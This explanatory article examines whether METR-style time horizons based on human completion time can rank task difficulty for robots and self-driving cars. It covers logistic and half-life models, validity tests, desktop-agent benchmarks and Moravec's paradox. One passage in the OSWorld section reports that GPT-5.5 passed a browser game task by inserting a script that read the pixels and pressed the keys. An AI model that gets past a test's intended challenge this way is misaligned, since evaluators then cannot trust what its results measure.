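# Human completion time as a measure of difficulty for robots and self-driving cars

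## How human working time became a measure of AI capability

In late 2025, the best AI model on record could finish software tasks that take a skilled professional close to five hours about half the time. A model of the same generation reached only about two minutes on the same scale at making coffee in the real world. Both figures appear in a note by Thomas Kwa, a researcher at the AI evaluation nonprofit METR. He gave the coffee figure in a single line without a method, so it is a rough order of magnitude at most.

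Human completion time is how long a competent person takes to finish a task. An AI system's time horizon is the human completion time of the tasks it finishes with a stated probability, usually 50%. METR introduced time horizons in March 2025 with a chart that plotted them against the release dates of AI models. The chart circulated widely, and Nguyen and Fithian (2026) mention in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that the *New York Times* compared it to Moore's law, the long-running doubling of the number of transistors on a chip.

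The chart covers computer work, where longer tasks are usually harder. Robots and self-driving cars often fail at things people do in seconds, so it is unclear whether human completion time can also rank their tasks by difficulty. The answer depends largely on how METR calculates the number.

### How METR builds a time horizon

Before 2025, researchers mostly tracked AI progress with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) argues that models soon score near the top of any one benchmark, after which it no longer shows which model is better. Benchmarks therefore offered no good way to compare GPT-2, from 2019, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from 2025, so Kwa, West and colleagues used human completion time as a unit that suits both.

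METR pays professionals to attempt each task and times them. Typically about four people attempt each task, generally with the same instructions and tools that the AI will get. METR then takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, which is less distorted by one very slow attempt than an ordinary mean. If too few people succeed, it uses an expert's estimate instead. According to Nguyen and Fithian, this was the case for 29% of the 228 tasks in the suite that METR adopted in January 2026.

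AI agents then attempt the same tasks. Each agent is a language model plus a scaffold, the software that gives the model tools and feeds the results back to it. METR runs each agent several times on every task (about eight times in the 2025 study, six in later work) and marks each run as a success or a failure, regardless of how long the AI takes.

What remains is to relate success to human completion time. METR does this with a logistic curve, an S-shaped line that falls from near 1 for very short tasks to near 0 for very long ones:

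$$p = \sigma\big(\beta\,(\log h - \log t)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

Here *p* is the probability that the agent completes the task, and *t* is the task's human completion time, taken from METR's timings. For each agent, the fit finds *h*, the agent's 50% time horizon, and *β*, which sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The function *σ* turns any number into a probability. When *t* equals *h*, the bracket is zero and *σ*(0) is one half, so *h* marks the 50% point. Because the formula uses logarithms, going from one minute to two counts as much as going from one hour to two.

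OpenAI's o3, a model from 2025, had a measured 50% time horizon of about 110 minutes. Suppose, for illustration, that *β* is 0.86 with natural logarithms. For a 22-minute task, a fifth of the horizon, the bracket is log 5, or 1.61. Multiplying by 0.86 gives 1.38, and *σ*(1.38) is 0.80, so the curve predicts an 80% chance of success. For a 550-minute task, five times the horizon, the bracket is −1.61 and the predicted chance is 20%.

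The curve in that example is symmetric and is fitted with only two numbers, so its top and bottom cannot move separately. Kwa warns in his note for METR that better results on very long tasks can therefore lower a model's 80% horizon.

A 50% point also hides a lot of variation between tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives GPT-5 a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. GPT-5 always succeeded at around a third of the tasks that take humans 90 minutes to three hours, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The horizon is therefore a poor guide to how the model will do on any particular two-hour task.

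### From two seconds to a working week

Kwa and colleagues assembled 170 tasks in 2025. The shortest 66, which METR wrote for the study, are single steps that take one to 30 seconds, such as picking out the shell script from a list of four file names. Another 97 came from HCAST, a set of software tasks that take from one minute to 30 hours. One is to fix the input files of a molecular simulation (nine minutes), and another is to write custom graphics-processor code to speed up a program that tests trading strategies (eight hours). The last seven, from RE-Bench, are machine-learning research problems, each assigned a fixed time of eight hours. The task times draw on more than 800 human attempts totaling 2,529 hours, though researchers had to estimate the times of 21 tasks.

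Models succeeded less often on tasks that took humans longer. The logarithm of human completion time accounted for about four fifths of the variation in the models' average success rate. The 50% horizon was two seconds for GPT-2 and 110 minutes for o3. Between 2019 and early 2025, the 50% horizon of frontier models doubled every 207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. Horizons at 80% success were four to six times shorter but doubled at nearly the same rate, every 204 days.

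Kwa and colleagues trust the slope of the trend more than any single model's horizon. Tasks with the same human completion time differ widely in difficulty for AI, so a suite that happens to contain easy ones raises every model's horizon but leaves the slope about the same. In a later reanalysis that supports them, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) carried the uncertainty in the human times through the whole calculation and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variant. The horizons were less robust, since a systematic error in the human times as large as the usual spread between people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

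During 2026 models began to exceed the range that the tasks could measure reliably. In January METR (2026) moved to the larger suite and re-estimated 14 models, mostly with small changes. But no task in the suite took people more than 30 hours, and in a March analysis of its modelling choices METR (2026) judged the selection of tasks a bigger source of uncertainty than the statistics. Claude Opus 4.6 had by then scored about 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, did not take the 12-hour figure literally, because there were few long tasks and their human times were more often guesses. By May METR's own chart carried a warning that readings above 16 hours were unreliable.

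On 20 November 2026 METR published a major update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, in which Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn that those capabilities are also becoming harder to measure. The update adds more open-ended work and tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones, according to MIT Technology Review, as summarized in Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). Citing The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. Faisal adds that the human times in the new suite are mostly estimates. The top of the scale therefore depends on expert opinion about how long people would need, while the lower part is based largely on timing people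 as they worked.

The models did worse on open-ended tasks. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful, although Newsroom America also relays that Opus 5.5 reached "borderline above the bar" on this kind of task. A year earlier, the rating was "clearly below the bar".

### What the number covers

METR's tasks are primarily in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and none requires a machine to handle physical objects or drive a car. METR states that a two-hour horizon does not mean an AI can do all the intellectual work a person can do in two hours. It expects horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work.

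The tasks are also unusually self-contained, with clear instructions and a result that a program can check. Kwa and colleagues scored the longer tasks in their 2025 study on 16 kinds of "messiness", including whether the surroundings change while the agent works, as they normally do in a kitchen or on a road. Models did worse on messier tasks than on cleaner ones of the same length, but improved at a similar rate on both.

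A task's human completion time depends on how well the person already knows the work. METR's professionals start each task without prior context, much as a new hire or a freelancer would. When Kwa and colleagues tried the method on real changes to METR's own code, contractors took five to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it. The AI's results matched what the contractors' times would predict, but fell short of what the maintainers' times would predict. A time horizon therefore means little unless it specifies whose times it is based on.

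METR also has a rule for what counts as a single task. It treats a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because many people could split them up and work in parallel. A long task is more like debugging a complicated system, where each repair exposes a new problem that makes sense only to someone who knows what came before. It is not obvious whether a day of driving is more like one long task or many short ones.

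A 50% success rate is a low bar for a machine that can break things or hurt someone. In a note for METR, Kwa acknowledges that some tasks are worth automating only at success rates of 98% or more. He estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would take around 300 highly varied tasks in every band of human completion time, with well under 1% of them faulty. If 2% of the tasks were broken, no model could score 99%, and every model's measured 99% horizon would be zero.

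### Other meanings of "horizon" in robotics

Roboticists used the word "horizon" before METR did, but with a different meaning. In robotics papers, a "long-horizon" task is usually one with many steps that depend on each other, such as clearing a table, rinsing the plates and loading a dishwasher. A person might need five minutes for this, which would make it a short task on METR's chart, between looking up a fact and repairing a small bug.

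The horizon of an experiment can also mean its episode length, the maximum number of time steps a trial can run before the robot or simulator resets. The experimenter chooses this limit, and it has no fixed relation to how long a person would take to do the task.

In planning and control, the horizon is how far ahead the machine works out its actions. A policy is the program or trained network that turns a robot's observations into movements. If a policy produces 50 movements at a time for a robot that makes 50 a second, its planning horizon is one second. The same robot may work for an hour by planning repeatedly, so a robot with a short planning horizon can have a long time horizon in METR's sense, and a long planning horizon doesn't guarantee a long time horizon.

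### Two assumptions behind the scale

METR based its statistical method on item response theory, which is used to analyse tests of human ability. The usual version estimates a question's difficulty from people's answers, so a question that even able people tend to get wrong counts as hard. METR instead uses the time humans take to complete a task as a stand-in for its difficulty, meaning how likely a given system is to fail the task under stated conditions. This produces a score in minutes and hours that anyone can understand. But the substitution works only if two things are true.

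Nguyen and Fithian's definition of the time horizon requires a model's success rate to fall steadily as human completion time rises. Otherwise, the success curve might cross 50% in several places or nowhere, and there would be no single horizon. Longer software tasks are mostly harder for models, though the relationship is less neat than the logistic curve implies. When Nguyen and Fithian estimated the curve's shape from the data, difficulty barely rose between two and 30 minutes. Extending a model's horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold gains. Kwa mentions a worse case that he cannot explain. On a set of paid freelance programming jobs, OpenAI found no correlation between a model's success and a job's price, which ought to track the hours the job takes.

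If a robot doing physical work runs some risk of an unrecoverable error in each minute of a job, it will fail more often at longer jobs of the same kind, as a scale based on human completion time requires. However, Moravec's paradox, the claim that perception and movement are easy for people but harder for machines than reasoning, predicts that some tasks will be harder for machines than others that take people longer.

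The same conversion from time to difficulty also has to hold across kinds of task, so that ten minutes of debugging and ten minutes of folding laundry are about equally hard for the machine. There is already some evidence against this within office work. Faisal reports a calculation by the author and investor Ramez Naam, based on internal data published by OpenAI and Google DeepMind. It puts 80% horizons on real tasks at about 16 and nine minutes, respectively, while extrapolating from METR's chart gives values 41 and 33 times higher. Naam adjusted the OpenAI figure, so the exact ratio is uncertain, but the adjustment alone is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

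The two assumptions can fail separately. Folding may well get harder for a robot with every extra garment, just as debugging gets harder with every extra hour, and the robot would then have a valid time horizon for laundry. But a single scale of human completion time for both laundry and software could still wrongly rank an afternoon of programming as harder than folding one shirt.

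## When a longer task is a harder task

A longer task gives a machine more chances to go wrong, even if the later steps are no harder than the earlier ones. Suppose a job consists of many steps, and a serious error at any step ruins the job. A system that gets each step right 99% of the time finishes ten steps about 90% of the time, 69 steps about half the time and 200 steps about 13% of the time.

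### From a chain of steps to a half-life

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, used this idea to explain why success falls with human completion time in METR's data. Let *λ* be the failure rate, the chance of a fatal error per minute of human completion time. Cut a task of *t* minutes into *n* equal pieces, so that each piece has a chance of about *λt/n* of ruining the task. The agent succeeds only if it gets through all of them:

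$$P(\text{success}) = \left(1-\frac{\lambda t}{n}\right)^{n} \longrightarrow e^{-\lambda t} \quad \text{as } n \to \infty$$

The number of pieces drops out, so an hour of work is equally risky whether one sees it as a single 60-minute task or as six 10-minute ones. Setting the chance of success to *p* and solving for the time gives the horizon at that level:

$$h_p = \frac{-\ln p}{\lambda}$$

For *p* = 0.5 the numerator is 0.69, so an agent with a failure rate of 0.01 per minute has a 50% horizon of 69 minutes. Ord calls this the agent's half-life, because radioactive atoms decay in the same way. An agent that has worked for an hour without failing is as likely to get through the next hour as it was to get through the first. Doubling a task's length squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work.

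The horizons for higher success rates are fixed fractions of the half-life: about a third at 80%, a seventh at 90% and a seventieth at 99%. An agent with a 50% horizon of 70 minutes could do tasks of only about a minute with 99% reliability. Halving the failure rate doubles all of these horizons, which would explain why METR's 50% and 80% horizons have grown at nearly the same pace.

Ord's curve fitted METR's results about as well as the logistic curve did, with one adjustable number instead of two, though he did not run a formal comparison. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% horizon was 15 minutes and its 50% horizon was 59 minutes. The ratio is about a quarter, while Ord's curve predicts a third. He considered that close enough, given the noise in the data.

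METR's long tasks differ from its short ones in more than length. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) avoids this problem by using generated tasks that come in many lengths. Of three candidate curves, the one that assumes a constant chance of failure per step fit best in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. In the other eight, strong models stayed almost perfect up to some length, and then their success rate fell sharply.

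### Errors that an agent can repair

The derivation treats every error as fatal, but a programmer whose code crashes can read the error message and try again. Only unrepaired errors should count towards the failure rate. Suppose an agent makes a serious error every ten minutes on average. If it never repairs one, its 50% horizon is seven minutes. If it makes errors at the same rate but repairs 95% of them, a fatal error occurs every 200 minutes on average and the horizon is 139 minutes.

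Some of the growth in time horizons seems to come from better recovery from errors. Kwa and colleagues attributed 12 of 31 failed runs by a version of GPT-4 to repeating an action that had already failed, compared with two of 32 for o1, a later model. But many physical errors, such as breaking a plate, can't be undone.

People's success rates also fall more slowly than the formula predicts. In METR's data, people succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half. A constant failure rate would then imply about 6% success at 12 hours, but the actual figure was above 20%. People may be better at correcting their mistakes, but Ord noted that pooling people of different ability would produce the same pattern.

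In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), Ord dropped the assumption of a constant failure rate because of a new analysis that used a Weibull curve, which lets the rate rise or fall during a task. The best fit had a falling rate for every model, and the rate fell even faster for people. This matters most when tasks must be done very reliably. The Weibull curve puts the 99% horizon at a twentieth of the length that METR's logistic curve implies. Both curves fit the data about equally well, so Ord regards 99% horizons as deeply uncertain.

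*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) showed that a curve of this kind cannot reveal whether the failure rate falls within a task. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of all tasks have a constant failure rate of 0.1 per minute and the other half 0.001. Average success is then 51% on 30-minute tasks and 47% on 60-minute tasks. If all tasks shared a single constant rate, success would instead drop from 51% to 26%. The failure rate appears to fall with time only because nearly all the long tasks that succeed belong to the half with the lower rate.

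Zhao also tested whether a step is equally risky in a short task and in a long one. Qwen3-8B, an open model, worked through 100 chains of simple arithmetic, eight times each at 24 steps and at 48. It got the first 24 steps right in 87% of runs when the task ended there, but in only 72% when the same steps began a 48-step task. A second model, gpt-oss-20b, showed a larger drop between 48 and 96 steps. Much of the effect came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt. Arithmetic chains are far from agentic work, and both models are small, but the result is a reason not to extrapolate a failure rate from short tasks to long ones.

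### When a minute of one job is riskier than a minute of another

In the constant-rate model, success depends on the failure rate multiplied by the time. Human completion time therefore puts tasks in the right order only if their failure rates are similar. All the numbers in this table are invented:

| Task | Human completion time | Fatal errors per minute | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple cloth fold | 5 seconds | 6 | 61% |
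| Ordinary cloth fold | 10 seconds | 6 | 37% |
| Elaborate cloth fold | 20 seconds | 6 | 14% |
| Software repair | 60 minutes | 0.002 | 89% |
| Larger software repair | 240 minutes | 0.002 | 62% |

At six fatal errors a minute, the machine lasts ten seconds on average before it ruins the fold. The ordinary fold takes a sixth of a minute, so the exponent is −6 × 1/6 = −1, and the chance of success is *e*⁻¹, or about 0.37. The one-hour repair has a rate of 0.002 fatal errors a minute, so the exponent is −0.002 × 60 = −0.12, and the chance of success is about 0.89. The repair takes 360 times as long as the fold, but the machine is much more likely to fail at the fold.

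Within each kind of work, the longer task is always harder, so the machine has a usable time horizon for cloth (seven seconds) and another for software (five hours and 47 minutes). But if the five tasks were pooled, the hour-long repair would be the easiest, and a single curve fitted to the results would show success rising with task length.

A task that people finish sooner than another is harder for the machine if its failure rate is higher by a factor greater than the ratio of the two times. Folding the cloth takes ten seconds, 360 times less than the one-hour repair, but its failure rate is 3,000 times higher, so it is the harder task. If its failure rate were below 0.72 per minute, it would be easier than the repair, as its shorter time suggests.

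Large differences of this kind exist even among computer tasks. METR found that time horizons in mathematics were similar to those in software, but horizons for operating a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter, partly because the models perceived the screen poorly. If failure rates are constant, a model is about as likely to fail during one minute of such work as during 40 to 100 minutes of programming.

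### What a minute is worth in software

METR's logistic formula assumes that every doubling of human completion time adds the same amount of difficulty. In October 2026 Nguyen and Fithian checked that assumption using results from 26 AIs on METR's 228 tasks. Their main statistical model estimates a hidden difficulty for each task, mostly from how often the AIs solved it. The model also fits a curve for average difficulty as a function of human completion time, which can bend or flatten but never fall.

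The fitted curve is close to METR's straight line except between two and 30 minutes, where it is nearly flat. If a 30-minute task is no harder than a two-minute one, its failure rate per minute must be about one-fifteenth as high.

Nguyen and Fithian tested the new curve on groups of tasks they had left out when fitting it. It predicted success better than the straight line on all 12 of their measures. Most of the gain came from AIs with horizons of two to 15 minutes, whose results depend most on the flat stretch.

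Repeated attempts at a task also tended to end the same way. In 83% of cases, an AI either succeeded on every attempt at a task or failed on every one, while the straight-line model predicts about 60% if attempts are independent. If failures mostly happened at random, in any minute of a task, the results would be more mixed. It seems more likely that an AI usually either has or lacks what a particular task requires, and that long tasks are harder partly because they require more.

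Nguyen and Fithian list five conditions for a scale like METR's to be valid. They assume three of them: that the tasks represent the work of interest, that one number for each task and one for each AI describe the results well enough, and that human completion time has a clear meaning and is measured well. They test the other two, which they call predictiveness and comparability.

Predictiveness means that human completion time must predict difficulty. The test is to compare how steeply the conversion curve rises with how widely the tasks scatter around it. METR's suite passes as a whole, but fails between two and 30 minutes, where the curve is flat. Comparability means that an equal step in time should represent an equal step in difficulty anywhere on the time scale, which does not hold there either.

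They single out robotics for a similar check. They think a time horizon for robots would be worth having because it would let the public follow progress, but they warn that human completion time may not be the best property of a physical task to base it on.

### Short tasks that stay hard on a screen

*OSWorld 2.0* (XLANG Lab and collaborators, June 2026) tested AI agents on tasks that also depend on sight and timing. The benchmark consists of 108 jobs on a working desktop, such as filing an expense claim from receipts scattered across several programs. The median job takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours. The agents work from screenshots, and the best one, Claude Opus 4.8, completed 20.6% of the jobs.

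The researchers sorted the jobs by estimated human time and counted a job as hard for agents if five models averaged less than 30% of the available points. Longer jobs were more often hard, as in METR's data. The share of hard jobs was 44.4% among those that take people under 30 minutes, 57.4% among those between 30 minutes and two hours, and 76.3% among those over two hours.

Only 11.1% of the shortest jobs were easy for agents, meaning that agents scored above 70% on average. The published percentages suggest that this group had just nine jobs. If so, each job accounts for 11 percentage points, and the exact figures deserve little weight. The researchers attribute the agents' difficulty to perception and interaction. In one booking task, a pop-up advertisement keeps moving around the screen. A person closes it without thinking, but by the time an agent has looked at a screenshot and decided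 where to click, the pop-up has moved. Agents had similar trouble with jobs that involve checking an edited image or video by eye.

GPT-5.5 got around one such problem when it had to play the dinosaur-jumping game in the Chrome browser. It passed by inserting a script that read the pixels and pressed the keys. A robot that has to catch a moving object cannot change its surroundings in the same way.

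GPT-5.5 fully completed 24% of the jobs that take people less than 45 minutes and none of those that take more than 163 minutes. For Claude Opus 4.7, the figures were 20% and zero. So success falls as human completion time rises. But no model in this breakdown reached 50% even in the shortest group, so a 50% horizon can't be read from these results. Extending the curve to shorter jobs would mean assuming that those jobs are easy for the agents, and the moving pop-up is a reason to doubt that.

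### Three tests for a new domain

Human completion time can measure difficulty in a new domain only if success falls as that time rises, which it may not. Nguyen and Fithian point out that METR found only a weak relationship on questions about videos, perhaps because the answer can depend on a single moment even in a long video.

The evidence from office work is mixed. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) had experienced workers rate more than 60,000 answers by 41 language models to text-based tasks from the workers' own occupations. In 11 of 22 groups of occupations, success clearly fell as human completion time rose. In the rest, including healthcare support and legal work, the slope was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Some of those groups were small, so a modest decline could have gone undetected, but a time horizon isn't meaningful without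 a clear decline.

A domain can pass that test and still have a curve too flat to be very useful, so steepness needs a separate test. Across all the office tasks, making a task ten times longer lowered the log-odds of success by 0.27, which reduces a 60% chance of success to 53%. Mertens and colleagues put the drop for METR's data at 1.08, which reduces 60% to 34%. Errors in the workers' time estimates could flatten the office curve, but the typical estimate would have to be wrong by a factor of 5.5 to explain the whole gap.

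When the success rate falls as slowly with task length as it does for the office tasks, the tasks that a model finishes 80% of the time are more than 100,000 times shorter than those it finishes half the time. A small improvement in the model then greatly lengthens its horizon. Mertens and colleagues therefore prefer to track progress by the success rate on tasks of a given length.

They suggest that the slope reflects how quickly the chain of dependent steps grows as tasks get longer. If that is right, the slope should also vary between physical jobs. It should be steeper for stacking taller towers, where one slip can undo all the earlier work, than for wiping larger tables, where the robot can go back over a spot it missed.

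The last test is whether the curve from one domain also fits another. This requires giving the same system tasks from both domains that take people equally long, and checking whether it succeeds equally often. Measuring a good horizon separately in each domain isn't enough. METR's horizons for mathematics and software are close to each other, while those for operating a computer by sight differ from both by a factor of 40 to 100.

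If the two curves differ only by a constant factor, we can still convert between them. In the invented example, one minute of folding is as risky as 3,000 minutes of programming. With real tasks, the factor may change with task length or as models improve. If it does, a horizon measured on software tasks doesn't give a reliable estimate of the horizon for folding cloth.

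## Moravec's paradox and the evidence for it

AI researchers noticed long before METR's chart that machines could solve problems people find hard but fail at things people do without thinking. In 1961 a program by James Slagle solved calculus problems well enough to earn an A on an exam at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Researchers there did not have a robot that could see and move well enough to stack children's blocks until around 1970. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, called this an "unexpected paradox" in *Why People Think Computers Can't* (1982).

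Moravec's paradox is named after Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University. In his book *Mind Children* (1988), he wrote that it is fairly easy to make computers match adults at intelligence tests or checkers, but "difficult or impossible" to give them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. If that holds generally, ranking tasks by human completion time could put them in the wrong order of difficulty for machines. How wrong the order would be depends on the version of the paradox, since people use the name for several different claims.

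### What the early robots showed

Slagle's program needed only about a hundred facts. Most were simple rules of algebra, and a few were used to estimate which of two problems would be easier. Minsky concluded that expert knowledge can be very hard to discover yet short once written down. A child playing with blocks needs far more knowledge, including knowledge of shape, balance, space and time.

In *Easy Things Are Hard*, a section of *The Society of Mind* (1986), Marvin Minsky describes the block-building robot he made with his colleague Seymour Papert. It needed hundreds of small programs. Some found the edges of the blocks in the camera image, while others recognized the robot's own hand or checked by touch that a block was where it appeared to be. The robot also needed a way to avoid taking blocks from the tower it was building. People do all this without noticing, and Minsky wrote that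 "we're least aware of what our minds do best".

Moravec, who worked on mobile robots, reports in *Robots That Rove* (1984) that Shakey, a robot from around 1970, took about an hour to find a block and a ramp in a simple scene. The Stanford Cart, another early robot, moved one meter at a time and computed for about 15 minutes before each move, so it needed five hours to cross a large room. METR would count a completed crossing as a success, because its method ignores how long the machine takes. The Cart's slowness is therefore evidence of how much computation the task required, and only indirectly of how likely the robot was to fail.

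Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, drew the more radical conclusion in the 1980s that researchers should build machines that sense and act before trying to build machines that reason. According to Kirsh's *Today the earwig, tomorrow man* (1991), Brooks thought that about 97% of human activity needs no concepts at all. Kirsh replied that a robot's success at following corridors doesn't show that the same approach will lead to higher skills. He also pointed out that speakers surely use concepts when they choose among dozens of words within a fraction of a second, which means that a task that takes people almost no time can still involve thought.

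### Three claims under one name

One claim is that seeing and moving need more computation than reasoning. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, based his estimate on the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. He reckoned that it detects edges and motion at a million points ten times a second, and that a vision program needs about 100 instructions per detection:

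$$10^6 \times 10 \times 100 = 10^9 \text{ instructions per second}$$

The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so Moravec estimated the whole brain's computing power at 10¹⁴ instructions per second. This estimate assumes that the rest of the brain does as much computing for its size as the retina does.

Moravec's own figures show that reasoning can also take a lot of computation. He rated Deep Blue, the machine that beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997, at the equivalent of 3 × 10¹² instructions per second. That is 3,000 times his figure for the retina, although the retina handles only the first stage of seeing. A lack of computing power can't explain why robots still struggle, either. Erdil (2024), in *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, estimates that the brain performs 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁶ operations per second, which is similar to a single H100, a chip widely used for AI.

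Today "Moravec's paradox" more often refers to a reversal, in which whatever is easy for people is hard for machines and vice versa. The essay *Moravec's Paradox Comes From The Availability Heuristic* notes that this is probably not what Moravec meant. In *The Universal Robot* (1991), Moravec judged average computers to be a million times better than people at arithmetic, about equal at chess and theorem proving, and a million times worse at perception and movement. Chess is hard for people, so under a strict reversal computers should have been much better than people at it. He also listed common sense among computers' weaknesses, so he wasn't simply contrasting mind and body.

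Moravec's paradox also refers to a forecast that machines will take over physical work last. In 1998 Moravec compared the growth of computing power to a rising flood, with arithmetic in the lowlands, chess and theorem proving in the foothills, and locomotion, hand-eye coordination and social interaction on the peaks. But in 1991 he had predicted that robots would cook gourmet meals and clean bathrooms between 2000 and 2010, which was far too early. Even a correct forecast of this kind would be weak evidence about difficulty, since expensive robots or strict safety rules could also delay automation.

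### The evolutionary argument

Moravec's explanation was that natural selection has worked on seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, but on abstract thought for perhaps less than 100,000. He assumed that longer selection produces more efficient designs, and that these are harder for engineers to match. He added that people underrate their oldest skills because they use them without conscious effort.

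The evolutionary ages are plausible for seeing and walking, but it is hard to assign one to an actual task such as tying shoelaces, which nobody evolved to do. Moravec wrote in *Ripples and Puddles* (2000) that clerks read symbols with the abilities their ancestors used to identify berries and mushrooms. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan goes further in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* (2026), an essay for AI as Normal Technology. He suspects that abstract reasoning may not be a separate skill, and that nobody can build it without the older abilities.

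An old skill also isn't necessarily well designed. Basic communication is very old, yet computers exchange information much faster than people do. Erdil answers that selection must also have favored the skill strongly, and that being good at communicating is of little use when nobody else is. This repairs the argument but makes it harder to test, because past selection pressure is difficult to measure. Erdil proposes estimating it roughly from the gap between average people and the best people after equal training. Strong selection should have left people nearly equal, so he expects AI to first automate the tasks at which people differ most, such as mathematical research.

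The evidence is weakest for the step from an efficient design to a difficult engineering problem. If older skills were harder to build, walking should be harder for robots than buttoning a shirt. In the interview *Ken Goldberg on why your robot butler isn't here yet*, Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, describes a four-legged robot that costs about $2,000 and climbs over rubble. But in A3's *Marketing's Paradox* (2025), he says that dexterity is still far behind mobility and that robots can't, for example, button a shirt. Vision is ancient too, and Narayanan points out that machines became much better at recognizing objects around 2012. The main ideas behind that advance dated from the 1980s, but researchers had lacked fast enough chips.

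Moravec may also have overstated how much knowledge people inherit through evolution. He wrote that the brain contains a billion years of experience of the world. Erdil calculates that storing the strengths of the brain's 100 trillion connections would take about 100 terabytes, more than 100,000 times what the human genome can hold. Genes can therefore specify the brain's general layout and how it learns, but not most of what a person knows. Moravec noted the same mismatch in 1998. Engineers may not need to copy half a billion years of evolution's design if they can find another way of learning that works well enough with more data.

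The claim that people underrate skills they use without effort has better support. For *Software and Hardware for General Robots* (2020), the roboticist Eric Jang filmed himself opening a bag of dates. He counted about 14 motor and cognitive skills in 36 seconds of video, such as tightening his grip when the bag slipped and trying something else when the seal held. He noticed them only when he went through the video frame by frame. But talking also feels effortless, and chatbots became fluent before robots became dexterous. So the ease with which people use a skill is not a reliable sign that it will be hard for machines.

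Even if every premise were true, the argument would show only that skills people find effortless are hard to build into machines. It gives no reason to think that skills that take people effort are easy to build, so it supports at most half of Moravec's paradox.

### Scarce data, costly hardware and slow trials

Fluent chatbots fit a simpler explanation, that machines learn fastest where people have already recorded the work. Goldberg estimates that large language models learn from the equivalent of 100,000 years of data. People wrote most of that text for other purposes. No comparable record exists of what a hand feels and does while it peels an orange, so researchers have to create one. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025) also predicts that physical work will be automated after cognitive work, without mentioning evolution. It cites the cost of physical data, the wider range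 of physical tasks and the practical difficulties of working in the real world.

Goldberg also explains the paradox by the number of ways a robot can move. An object in space has six degrees of freedom, three for position and three for orientation, and a hand with fingers adds about 20. Language is a one-dimensional string drawn from perhaps 20,000 common words. But counting possibilities doesn't show that movement is harder than language. A 20-word string from that vocabulary has about 10⁸⁶ possible forms, while a hand with 20 joints, each in one of 100 positions, has 10⁴⁰ possible poses. A movement is a series of poses, so there can be more possible movements than 20-word strings, but only if each movement is divided finely enough. Difficulty depends more on how many examples a system needs before it can ignore nearly all the possibilities.

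He also doubts that better models of the world would be enough. When someone pushes a pencil across a table with one finger, it soon turns away. Its path depends on tiny points of contact that nobody can see, so neither people nor robots can predict it exactly. People deal with this by curling their fingers around the pencil so that it can't escape whichever way it turns. A robot likewise needs movements that still work when its predictions are wrong.

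Learning such movements takes time. Thousands of copies of a software agent can practice at once, but a robot arm that needs ten seconds per grasp can make at most 8,640 attempts a day, so a million attempts would take it almost four months. More robots would shorten the wait, but Forethought put the price of a humanoid at roughly $30,000 to $150,000. Simulated practice is cheaper, and Moravec was already proposing it in 1991, though according to A3's article it can teach a robot only so much about unstructured places.

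Sometimes a robot's hardware prevents it from doing a task. Jang doubted that one home robot could open his dryer, because the door swings towards a nearby wall and the robot's base would be in the way. No amount of data would fix that. But he also mentions a 2008 video in which the same type of robot tidied a room while a person controlled it remotely. The hardware was good enough for that job, but the robot lacked the ability to control itself.

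The evolutionary and data explanations often predict the same order of automation, because skills that evolved long ago tend to be ones that nobody writes down. Their predictions differ for old skills that machines can practice many times or learn from large datasets. Vision is the clearest example, and it supports the data explanation. If that explanation is right, the gap between robots and software could close quickly once companies collect enough robot data, which would soon make any factor for converting between their time horizons out of date.

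### Has anyone tested the paradox?

Narayanan argues that nobody has. A proper test would take a sample of tasks, rate how hard each one is for people and for AI, and plot the two ratings against each other. He thinks the paradox looks true only because researchers pay attention to two of the four possible combinations. His examples are:

| | Easy for AI | Hard for AI |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy for people** | Judging how bright an image is, playing tic-tac-toe | Playing soccer |
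| **Hard for people** | Searching the web | Picking hit songs, predicting stock prices |

Researchers seldom discuss tasks that are easy for both people and AI, because nothing is left to solve, or tasks that are hard for both, because they make no progress on them. Suppose there are 100 tasks in each of the four boxes, so that difficulty for people and difficulty for AI are unrelated. If researchers discuss all the tasks in the soccer and web-search boxes but only ten in each of the other two, the tasks they discuss will show a strong reversal, with a correlation of about −0.8 between the two difficulties.

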